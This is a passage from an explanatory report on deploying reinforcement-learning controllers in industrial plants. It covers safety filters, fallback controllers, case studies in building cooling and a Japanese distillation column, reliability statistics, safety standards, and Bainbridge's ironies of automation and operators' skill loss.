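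| Operators who need explanations | Nobody knows why a valve moved | Advice-only stage |
| Decisions in real time | A new setpoint is due within a minute | Supervisory control, with fast loops left to PID |
| Delays | A hall warms up an hour after the boiler starts | Recent history among the inputs; written rules for slow decisions |

The last column is only a rough guide. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) points out that researchers often propose the same remedy for different challenges, and that one challenge can cause another.

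### Advice first, then limited control

Before a policy controls the plant, engineers can feed it past operating data and compare its choices with what the operators did. This catches plainly bad choices, but it can't show what would have happened if the plant had followed the policy. The result still matters because a system's owners often grant access only if the first policy reaches a minimum level of performance, according to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues.

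In the advice-only stage, the policy receives live readings and recommends actions, and an operator decides whether to carry them out. For the factory heating network, that means 96 recommendations a day, which a person can check. A controller that acts every second would need a different arrangement, such as an engineer reviewing samples afterwards.

Rejected recommendations can reveal constraints that nobody wrote down. For example, an operator might refuse to start a boiler because a contractor is working next to it. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, operators and managers often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them, and the logs contain few violations from which an algorithm could learn them. The stage is less informative about abnormal situations because operators are likely to ignore the advice then, and nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

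Next, engineers may let the policy write setpoints directly to the control system, while PID loops continue to handle the fast corrections. They typically limit each setpoint's range and how quickly it can change. For example, the policy might be allowed to set the boiler temperature between 60 and 80 °C and change it by at most 2 °C every 15 minutes. Moving from 70 to 80 °C then takes five steps, or more than an hour, so an operator has time to notice a mistake. These limits also slow the response to a sudden cold spell.

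Limits on individual setpoints can't exclude dangerous combinations. A low boiler temperature and a slow pump may each be acceptable alone, but together they could leave the halls cold.

### Action masks and safety filters

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If a boiler has to rest for 30 minutes between starts, the mask removes "start" from the available actions until that time has passed. Masking works well for rules that depend only on the action and on facts the control system already has.

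A safety filter predicts what an action would do and, if necessary, changes it. A common version selects the action a that minimises

(a − action proposed by the policy)²

subject to the predicted state staying within its limits. If the proposal is safe, it passes unchanged.

The buffer tank from the frozen-sensor example shows how this works. It has a floor area of 10 m² and receives 30 m³ per hour. Suppose the filter has to keep the level below 3.5 m for the next 15 minutes. The predicted level is

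level + (30 − outflow) × 0.25 ÷ 10

so the outflow must be at least 30 − 40 × (3.5 − level). At a level of 3.4 m, the minimum is 26 m³ per hour. If the policy proposes 24, the filter sends 26 to the pump.

A filter that checks only one step ahead can approve an action that leaves no safe choice later. Suppose the inflow can jump to 40 m³ per hour and the pump can remove at most 35. During a surge, the level will rise by 0.5 m per hour even with the pump at full capacity, so the filter has to keep enough space free beforehand for the longest surge engineers expect.

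The filter also depends on an accurate model and accurate readings. When the sensor freezes at 1.8 m, the filter calculates that the tank has ample room and allows the low outflow that eventually floods it. A filter that relies on the same sensor as the policy gives no protection against this fault.

Research results on filters are encouraging within these limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite work in which a safety layer let an algorithm learn a task without violating any constraints, and in some cases the result carried over to real equipment. Other methods satisfy the constraints only after training, so they can be trained in a simulator but not on the plant.

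### Fallback controllers and shutdown systems

When a learned controller leaves its permitted range, a simple, trusted controller can take over. The hand-written rules did this in the Darmstadt trial. However, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that designers shouldn't explicitly rely on such a fallback.

The fallback controller takes over after something has already gone wrong, possibly from a state it would never have reached by itself. If the learned controller has emptied the hot-water tank just before the morning shift, the old rule-based controller may be unable to heat the halls in time, although it never had this problem when it ran the plant alone. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the fallback from the edges of the permitted range and handing over control well before the plant reaches a limit.

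Control also shouldn't return to the policy as soon as the readings look normal, because the two controllers could then alternate every few minutes, and each switch would disturb the plant again.

If the fallback fails too, the independent safety system stops the process. It needs its own sensors, logic and valves, because the failure of a shared sensor could disable both the controller and the safety system. Restarting a plant after a shutdown is also risky, so engineers want the safety system to act rarely.

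### Monitoring for drift

Sensors often don't directly measure the changes that make a policy outdated, such as the motor wear and pipe build-up that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention. One way to detect such changes is to compare predictions with results. If a model's error in forecasting the tank temperature rises from 0.5 to 2 °C over a few weeks, something has changed, but engineers can't tell from the error alone whether it is the tank, a sensor or the factory's demand.

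Engineers can also count how often the safety filter corrects the policy. A rising count is an early warning even if no limit has been broken, and anyone who looked only at the plant's performance would miss it.

Retraining adapts the policy to new conditions, but it can also lead the policy to treat faulty readings as normal. Engineers therefore need to check the data before retraining and test each new version before releasing it.

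### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually well-documented deployment by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment maker Trane. The controller ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Such plants cool water with refrigeration machines called chillers and release the heat outdoors through cooling towers.

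The researchers had no accurate simulator, so they trained on data from the plants. Every five minutes, their software generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Every combination satisfied 59 constraints on the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use, along with 24 readings that had to stay within limits, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building.

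The software rejected a combination if

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions > limit

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the water must not exceed 7.2 °C and the average prediction is 7.0 °C. With a spread of 0.1 °C the combination passes, but with a spread of 0.3 °C it fails, because the networks disagree too much. From the remaining combinations, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but less certain one, to collect new data. The researchers retrained the networks every day.

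The baseline was Trane's existing hand-written rules. Engineers had tuned these rules while preparing the buildings for the trials, so the baseline was stronger than it would be in a typical building. Each trial lasted three months. The two controllers ran on alternate days, and the researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each switch. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

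The learned controller used about 9% less energy in one building and 13% less in the other. It stayed within the limits on the 24 readings about as often as the rules did. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of one year with the next, although all the researchers worked for companies with an interest in the result. The controller saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the equipment was then running near its capacity, which left the controller few choices. A trial that covered a whole hot summer might have found a smaller saving.

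This result took a good deal of manual work. The old rules had nearly always made the same choices in the recorded data, so the networks learned to predict energy use while ignoring the controller's actions. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing between actions. The researchers responded by writing tests based on engineering knowledge, such as whether the predicted energy use changed correctly when the number of chillers changed. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for releasing a new model. They also found that training only on the learned controller's data worked better for some relationships, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data.

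Specifying the constraints was also difficult. The buildings' managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but had never had to write them all down as formulas. Some of the constraints they wrote contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old rules violated them too. Luo and colleagues had to work through these cases with Trane and relax some of the limits.

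A chiller could start or stop only once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so hand-written rules set the number of chillers running. The data contained missing values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck at one reading, as in the tank example. People noticed some of these faults only because they were watching the controller closely.

One of the controller's successes also shows why engineers have to keep monitoring it. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The controller learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water in the pipe. This is efficient as long as the error lasts, but if a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the same setting could make the water too warm until the networks have learned from new data.

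The old rules were the fallback and took over automatically if the learned controller exceeded a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either side could also switch the controller off. Someone at Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. The trials were too short to test the system with and without each of these precautions, so they don't show which ones were necessary.

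### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A control error can do much more damage in a chemical plant than in a shopping centre, where it might overheat the building for an hour. The ENEOS Materials distillation column in Yokkaichi separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The column has to keep its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and rain or snow can upset this balance. The companies say conventional automation couldn't manage this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

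Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the RL algorithm. Yokogawa (2022) describes the steps towards live control. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it. They checked the policy against past data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then against live data, asking experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. During this stage, operators entered the recommended valve positions themselves.

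The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without the intermediate stage of adjusting setpoints for conventional loops. The plant's existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in place, and the companies had a plan for software malfunctions. The whole project took 18 months. According to the two companies, all the products met their specifications and the operators basically only had to monitor the column.

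Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa claimed that steam use and CO₂ emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the column's total energy use.

Even for that steam, the evidence is weaker than in the cooling trials. Yokogawa doesn't explain in either announcement how the companies allowed for differences in weather, raw material or production between the periods they compared. The companies also compared RL with manual operation, so the result doesn't show how it would compare with a new, carefully designed MPC system. The result does suggest that RL can automate a task that the plant's existing controls could not.

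The companies' accounts of what happened after maintenance are hard to reconcile. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cites as evidence of robustness that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, reports that a new and more stable version started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Perhaps Yokogawa counts a revised version as the same model in the announcement. If so, the model's continued use is weaker evidence that the controller can cope with changes without being revised.

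The customer story describes the controller as a routine part of operations, and Chemical Processing reported in 2026 that it was still running. The production team keeps the column's level within 5% of its target and is working on a version that would keep it within about 2%.

Staff told Yokogawa that if anything goes wrong, they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. Operators used to adjust these two valves by hand, so the fallback is probably manual control by operators who now have little chance to practise it. During the 35-day test, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The same staff say that operators now feel comfortable with it.

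### Microsoft's Project Bonsai

Engineers can also lose the supplier behind a learned controller. Microsoft offered Project Bonsai as a service that let engineers who weren't AI specialists train controllers for industrial equipment, and presented the chemical maker SCG as a customer. In February 2023, Redmondmag's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (2023) relayed a report that Microsoft had laid off a team of about 100 people known internally by that name. *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* (Greener, 2023) reports that Microsoft had shut Bonsai down by October.

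Greener suggests that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had drawn attention away from the service, but this is the journalist's interpretation. The closure is evidence of Microsoft's priorities, not of how well the controllers worked. It still matters to plant owners, because a neural network may be impossible to update without the supplier's training software, whereas any control engineer can retune a PID loop.

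### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a controller has run for T hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is

e^(−λT)

This falls to 5% when λT is about 3. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below

3 ÷ T

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a company needs about 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show that such failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours. That is 34 years on a single unit. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

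By this rule, even if nothing dangerous happened during the 840-hour test on the column at Yokkaichi, the test rules out only failure rates above one in 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. Five years without a dangerous failure would rule out rates above one every 20 months.

Thirty-four identical units running at once would collect the hours in a year. This can work for robots or vehicles of the same model, but process plants differ too much from one another for engineers to simply add up their hours.

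The calculation also assumes that the recorded hours resemble future ones. A year without a power failure provides no evidence of how the controller would handle one. Engineers would need to see the controller survive about 300 power failures to show, with the same confidence, that it copes with at least 99% of them. At one every five years, that would take 1,500 years. They can simulate the failures instead, but the result is then only as reliable as the simulator.

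Retraining adds to the problem because it produces a new policy. In the cooling trials, each version was used for at most a day. Some evidence from the old version may carry over if the new one behaves almost identically, but engineers then have to show that it does, including in states the plant rarely enters.

A separate shutdown system makes the problem more manageable. If it is truly independent,

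accident rate = rate of dangerous controller failures × probability that the shutdown fails when needed

If a controller fails dangerously once in ten years and the shutdown system fails one time in 100, an accident happens once in 1,000 years on average. If a learned controller failed dangerously once a year, accidents would happen once in 100 years, and the company would need a shutdown system that fails only one time in 1,000 to return to the original rate. Showing that the controller fails less than once a year takes three years without a dangerous failure, instead of 34, and engineers can test a simple shutdown system regularly by triggering it on purpose. These accident rates are correct only if the controller and the shutdown system fail independently, which they would not if they shared a sensor.

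### What standards and law require

The international standards for functional safety rely on this separation. IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) applies its principles to process plants. A company first analyses the hazards of its plant, then assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how reliable it has to be. For functions that act only occasionally, the probability of failure must be below one in ten for SIL 1, one in 100 for SIL 2, one in 1,000 for SIL 3 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

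Under IEC 61511, a company also cannot assume that its ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, unless engineers have built that system to the safety standard. The company therefore gains nothing in its safety calculation from 34 years of evidence. But it can't simply assume that a new learned controller meets that rate either, and it still has to justify whatever rate it uses.

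Putting a neural network inside the safety function itself is much harder. IEC 61508 treats software faults as design errors and requires developers to prevent them through precise specifications, documented design and testing that gets stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers can't trace each of a network's weights back to a written requirement. For SIL 2 and above, the standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults.

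ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, offers more specific guidance. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The column at Yokkaichi, with its conventional interlocks, fits the second case. The report sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko Digital.

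ISO/IEC is developing a more formal specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements and entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3 will give examples of application, and voting on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, adds legal duties for makers of machines and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers industrial robots, packaging machines and a pump attached to a distillation column, but not the column itself. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, software can count as a safety component, and the Regulation singles out systems whose behaviour evolves by itself.

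If such a system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the law requires an independent body to assess it. This requirement doesn't apply to a learned controller that only optimises production, behind conventional safety equipment. Manufacturers therefore have a further reason to keep learning out of the safety function.

Manufacturers also had to consider the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, but the European Parliament and Council changed this with the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, says in its own *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and that the European Commission still has to write them. The French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP expects that machine makers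 will, in principle, no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. For other products with built-in AI, the Act's high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation already has some rules that bear on retraining. If someone changes a machine after its sale in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard that requires significant new protective measures, that person takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine reassessed. A factory that retrains a robot could fall under this rule. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time to keep them safe.

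## What is the automation paradox?

The automation paradox is the claim that as automation becomes more capable, rare human interventions matter more and people become less prepared to make them. The distillation column at Yokkaichi could become an example, because its operators now have little chance to practise adjusting the valves by hand.

Bainbridge set out the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mostly about process plants. She used "irony" to mean a situation whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. The paper became one of the most cited works on the subject. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch counted 1,800 citations of it by late 2016.

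### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge notes that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Designers can also automate only what they know how to specify. This leaves the operator with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought about supporting. In a heating network, these might include handling a pump failure during a cold spell, deciding which of two contradictory sensors to trust, and restarting the system after a power cut.

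The operator now has to monitor the automation and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects, and sets the process swinging around its target. The sense of how much to change and when fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Such an operator has to make a change and wait to see its effect. If the result looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the plant or the correction. Because automation tends to need help when something unusual is happening, Bainbridge concludes that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

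Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case that closely follows this pattern. The captain and staff captain of the cruise ship Crown Princess had entered unsuitable settings into its automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They left the bridge to the second mate, who didn't know about the settings. When the turns got worse, he switched to manual steering, as the usual advice recommends. His corrections made the swings larger until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

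Operators who take over also need to understand the process, because an unfamiliar fault calls for a new plan. Bainbridge points out that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that they gain this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom lessons without practice leave them with facts they don't fully understand and soon forget. The supervisors of her day had mostly learned by running plants manually, and she reports a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, the first years after a plant automates are a poor test of whether its people can manage without the automation. At Yokkaichi, the operators who judged the controller's advice had worked the valves themselves, which operators who join later will not have done.

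Finally, the operator needs a current picture of the plant. This includes the latest readings and what the operator has already predicted and decided, for example that the tank will be full by six and the boiler can stop at five. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who is out of the loop has no such picture when an alarm sounds, and may have time to build one if the tank will overflow in three hours, but not if it will overflow in three minutes.

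Operators gain manual skill, process knowledge and an awareness of the plant's current state by running the plant, which is the work that automation takes away. Bainbridge writes that the operator is given a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

Monitoring has its own difficulties. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to make these decisions faster or better than a person can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is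 unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose dirt is slowly building up in a heat exchanger, and a controller compensates by opening the steam valve a little further each day. If the valve starts at 60% open and opens by two percentage points a day, the temperature stays on target for 20 days. By then the valve is fully open, so the controller can no longer compensate and the temperature starts to fall. An operator who watches only the temperature gets no warning until the safety margin is gone. A person adjusting the valve by hand would probably have wondered in the first week why the exchanger needed so much steam.

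Something similar happened on a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco. According to Strauch, one of its four engines lost power at 41,000 feet, which pulled the nose to one side. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the pull. When it reached its limit and was no longer flying the aircraft, the 747 went into a steep spiralling dive. The pilots regained control shortly before it would have hit the sea, and they landed safely. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened if the captain had taken manual control as soon as the engine lost power. This had seemed less urgent because the autopilot was holding the course.

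Bainbridge also writes that supervising an automated plant is boring for operators but carries great responsibility, and that it gives them no chance to acquire the abilities this responsibility demands. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training. Operators who deal with alarms every day get plenty of practice, but those at a plant that needs help once every two years get almost none, so the company has to provide it in some other way. Simulators can supply some of the practice, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about. She also finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on them to supply the intelligence when the procedures don't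 cover a situation.

### A harder job or a less safe plant?

Some people conclude from this argument only that automation makes the human's remaining task harder. Others make the stronger claim that it makes the whole system less safe. The weaker claim can be true without the stronger one, because a harder task causes less harm if it comes up less often.

Suppose a controller fails once in 100 hours and the operators botch 2% of the resulting takeovers. If every botched takeover causes an accident, then

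accident rate = failures per hour × share of takeovers botched

which is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 per hour, or one accident every 5,000 hours. The company then installs a better controller that fails only once in 1,000 hours. The operators get less practice and botch more takeovers. The table shows what happens to accidents with three different guesses about how many more. All the numbers are invented.

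| Controller | Hours between failures | Takeovers botched | Hours between accidents | Accidents compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 2% | 5,000 | – |
| New | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | Half as many |
| New | 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 | The same |
| New | 1,000 | 30% | 3,333 | Half as many again |

The operators do worse in every row for the new controller, but the plant is less safe only in the last one. To tell which row a real plant is in, someone has to measure how often the automation fails and how often people mishandle the takeover, because arguments about psychology don't provide those rates.

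The formula is the same as the one for an independent shutdown system, with a person in place of the equipment. But engineers can keep a shutdown system reliable by testing it, even if the plant rarely needs it. If Bainbridge is right, an operator becomes less reliable because the controller has become more reliable, so a company can't assume that improving the controller will leave the operator's reliability unchanged.

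This effect is limited because operators can't botch more than 100% of takeovers, which is 50 times the original 2%. A controller that fails less than one-fiftieth as often would reduce accidents even if operators botched every takeover. The strong claim is most plausible for automation that still needs people's help fairly often but is reliable enough that they stop practising.

A rise in the share of takeovers that operators botch doesn't prove that they have lost skill. Suppose the old controller failed ten times per 1,000 hours. Nine of those failures were easy cases, which operators botched 1% of the time, and one was a hard case, which they botched 11% of the time, for an average of 2%. If the new controller handles the nine easy cases, operators face only the hard one, and their botched share rises to 11% even though they are as skilled as before. Accidents fall by almost half. Accidents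 would rise only if operators botched the hard case more than 20% of the time. A fair test of the paradox therefore has to compare the same kind of failure before and after automation.

The formula also treats all accidents as equally bad. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes what the psychologist Chris Wickens called the "lumberjack effect", in which automation can improve routine performance but lead to more catastrophic outcomes in unusual situations. If accidents halve but each does three times as much damage, total damage rises by half. This could happen with the heat exchanger, because the operator takes over with no margin left.

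Bainbridge concludes that automating a process doesn't necessarily remove its difficulties, but she doesn't make the strong claim. One study she cites found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Even the weak claim has exceptions. In another study, pilots reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it left them free to think.

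Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, states a general version of the weak claim, which she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. If she is right, accidents could still either rise or fall.

### Aviation's safety record

Airliners provide the best available test of the strong claim, because they have been highly automated for decades and airlines and authorities count flights and accidents carefully. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, the rate of fatal accidents fell by more than a third, from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

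Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that the newest generation of jets had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over the last ten years, roughly a third of the previous generation's rate. The figures omit the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause, but one more accident would not close the gap. Airbus' web page *Accident Rates* also reports that fatal accidents involving loss of control in flight are 90% rarer in the newest generation. Airbus credits flight envelope protection, software that stops pilots from flying the aircraft too slowly or banking it too steeply.

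Airbus sells these aircraft, and newer jets may also fly for airlines with better training and maintenance. Strauch, who calls Bainbridge's ironies "still unresolved", agrees that accidents have become rarer in aviation, refining and nuclear power. He attributes this partly to more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and better training. Even so, it is hard to argue that automation as a whole has made flying more dangerous.

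The figures are less informative about the arrangement that worried Bainbridge, in which a person supervises a machine and takes over when it fails. Envelope protection reverses these roles, because the pilot flies and the software steps in. Strauch's other examples, systems that warn pilots of high ground or of another aircraft on a collision course, also help a pilot who is already in control. These aids could have made aviation safer even if takeovers had become less reliable.

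Some accidents do involve a failed takeover. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the software lost the readings it needed to protect against a stall. Strauch writes that many simultaneous alarms made it harder for the pilots to diagnose the problem. They never regained control, and everyone on board died.

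Strauch adds an irony that Bainbridge did not discuss: automation can hide an operator's weaknesses as well as a machine's. The captain in a fatal 1994 crash near Columbus, Ohio, had failed two flight examinations and passed each on the second attempt. A colleague said the captain usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. The autopilot did not control airspeed, and on the approach before the crash, in cloud and light snow, the captain let the aircraft become too slow to fly.

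Such cases show that the mechanism is real, but not whether automation prevents more deaths than it causes. Endsley cites a study that found 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013. Testing the strong claim would also require the number of accidents that automation prevented, which accident reports don't include.

The debate about cars has the same gap. A driver who overlooks an obstacle will probably hit it when driving manually, but when supervising an automated car will hit it only if the automation misses it too. This favours automation, unless supervising makes drivers so inattentive that the advantage disappears. De Winter and Eisma (2024) pointed out that Tesla had ignored research on the negative effects of automation with "no indication of a significant increase in fatal accidents". *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) replies that this overlooks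 recalls by the US road safety regulator. Recalls are evidence of defects, but not of how many people would have died in the same cars without the automation.

Process plants have nothing like aviation's accident statistics, so for them the strong claim remains largely untested.

### The work that nobody records

The takeover formula assumes that a company knows how often its plant got into trouble before automation. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give a reason to doubt this. They argue that the job designers imagine always differs from the job people actually do, and that operators constantly adapt to make up the difference. They cite a study of anaesthetists who had received new monitoring equipment. Before every operation, the team had to go through an elaborate set-up to get a screen on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they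 came to call this the "normal" screen.

Failure logs omit the problems that operators prevent, so people who rely on the logs underestimate what operators do. Suppose a plant records ten failures per 1,000 hours, and its operators prevent another 100. New automation cuts the ten recorded failures to one, but it misses ten of the 100 that operators used to catch. The plant now has 11 failures per 1,000 hours, one more than before, although the project looked like a tenfold improvement when only the kind of failure already in the log was counted.

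The mistaken assumption here is that a machine can replace a person and leave everything else unchanged. Hollnagel and Dekker call this the substitution principle and say Bainbridge did not address it explicitly. It holds only if the parts of a system don't affect one another, but operators and machines clearly do.

They also argue that human variability is an "indispensable asset" that engineers have wrongly treated as a liability. Their article is conceptual and doesn't measure how often people's improvisations help or harm. Judging by the airliner figures, the balance probably depends on the task. Envelope protection restricts what pilots can do, and pilots lose control far less often in aircraft that have it. Such limits work when designers know in advance which actions are dangerous, and improvisation is most valuable when designers don't know this.

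Hollnagel and Dekker's example of the second situation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down by itself, and didn't tell pilots or airlines about it. The software activated in error on two flights, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots had to improvise a response, and 346 people died. Bainbridge's point about designer errors fits this case at least as well as her points about lost skill.

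### When the controller is learned

The steps in the argument about operators' skill and their picture of the plant's current state apply to any kind of controller. Operators lose practice because software works the valves for them, whether an engineer wrote it or it was fitted to data. Endsley accepts this and adds five ironies specific to AI, several of which change other steps.

The first change is that the operator's tasks become harder to specify. When engineers write the control logic, they can list the conditions in which it stops and hands over, so the tasks left to the operator can be written down, even if they are arbitrary. A learned controller works well in situations that resemble its training, but nobody has defined the limits of those situations. Endsley notes that even the developers may not know them, and that the operators, who usually had no part in the development, know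 still less. With the frozen level sensor, the policy kept running without requesting help, although it had no suitable response, so the operator had to discover that a takeover was needed.

Learning-based control also changes how operators monitor the system. Bainbridge wrote that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must reach them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if another method would work better. A neural network has no sequence of rules for an operator to trace. At Yokkaichi, for example, the unexpected valve movements left operators unsure whether to stop the controller. An operator who has seen many such moves succeed may reasonably stop questioning them, and will then be slower to question one that is wrong.

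Opaque automation existed long before machine learning. When a Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013, its automatic speed control had stopped controlling the speed after the pilots reduced thrust by hand. According to Strauch, neither the pilots nor their airline's instructors knew that it could do this. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley says that workers in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster also had difficulty seeing and understanding what the automated systems were doing. MPC can also be hard to follow when it adjusts dozens of valves at once. Boeing's engineers could have explained the speed control to the airline, but there may be nobody who can fully explain what a learned controller does.

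Retraining a controller can make some of its operators' experience misleading, a problem Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Operators learn where a controller is weak and watch it more closely there, but a new version may have different weaknesses. The networks in the cooling trials changed every day, far too often for anyone to learn how a particular version behaved. A company can avoid this by freezing the policy, but the policy will then slowly go out of date.

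Retraining can also make faults harder to see. A PID loop hides a fault by increasing its correction, but the valve position still reveals the problem. When the controller in the cooling trials learned to compensate for a chiller's inaccurate sensor, the fault became part of the system's baseline for normal operation.

Endsley also doubts that people will know when to pay more attention. She cites an analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of how well they understood a situation were only very weakly related to how well they actually understood it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the Autopilot system improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both can be true, because a driver may look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others, without easily being able to tell which is happening.

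Foundation models have weakened one of her ironies, the 2023 argument that AI can't take over whole jobs because it lacks common sense. The rest of her case requires only that a system sometimes fails and that a person then has to deal with it. Better language models may strengthen another of her ironies, that the more naturally a system communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it. An operator who sees a flickering reading or two gauges that disagree has reason to be careful, but a language model's fluent summary of the same readings may leave those signs out.

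## How much skill do operators lose when automation does the work?

Bainbridge argued that operators who stop running a process by hand gradually lose the ability to do it, but she didn't measure how much they lose. Researchers have since tested pilots, doctors, programmers and people running simulated plants. Nobody seems to have published measurements of control-room operators' skill before and after automation took over their plant, so any estimate for them has to draw on other kinds of work.

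Operators may lack a skill because it has faded or because they never had a chance to learn it. Suppose ten operators who have run a distillation column by hand for years score 90 out of 100 on average in a simulated upset. Five years after a learned controller takes over, half of them have retired. The five who remain score 80, and their five successors, who have never run the column by hand, score 50. The average has fallen 25 points to 65, but the experienced operators have lost only 10 points and the newcomers have lost none. A refresher course that assumes they once knew the job won't help the newcomers much.

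Manual skills, such as steering an aircraft, fade differently from cognitive skills, such as tracking what the process is doing, remembering the next step and working out which instrument is wrong.

### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned something and then stopped using it. They expressed the loss as an effect size:

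d = (average score later − average score after training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Immediately after training, performance had barely declined (d = −0.01). After more than a year without practice, it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations (d = −1.4). On a test with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the average would drop to 66. If scores follow the normal curve, only about 8% of people would have scored below 66 when their training was fresh.

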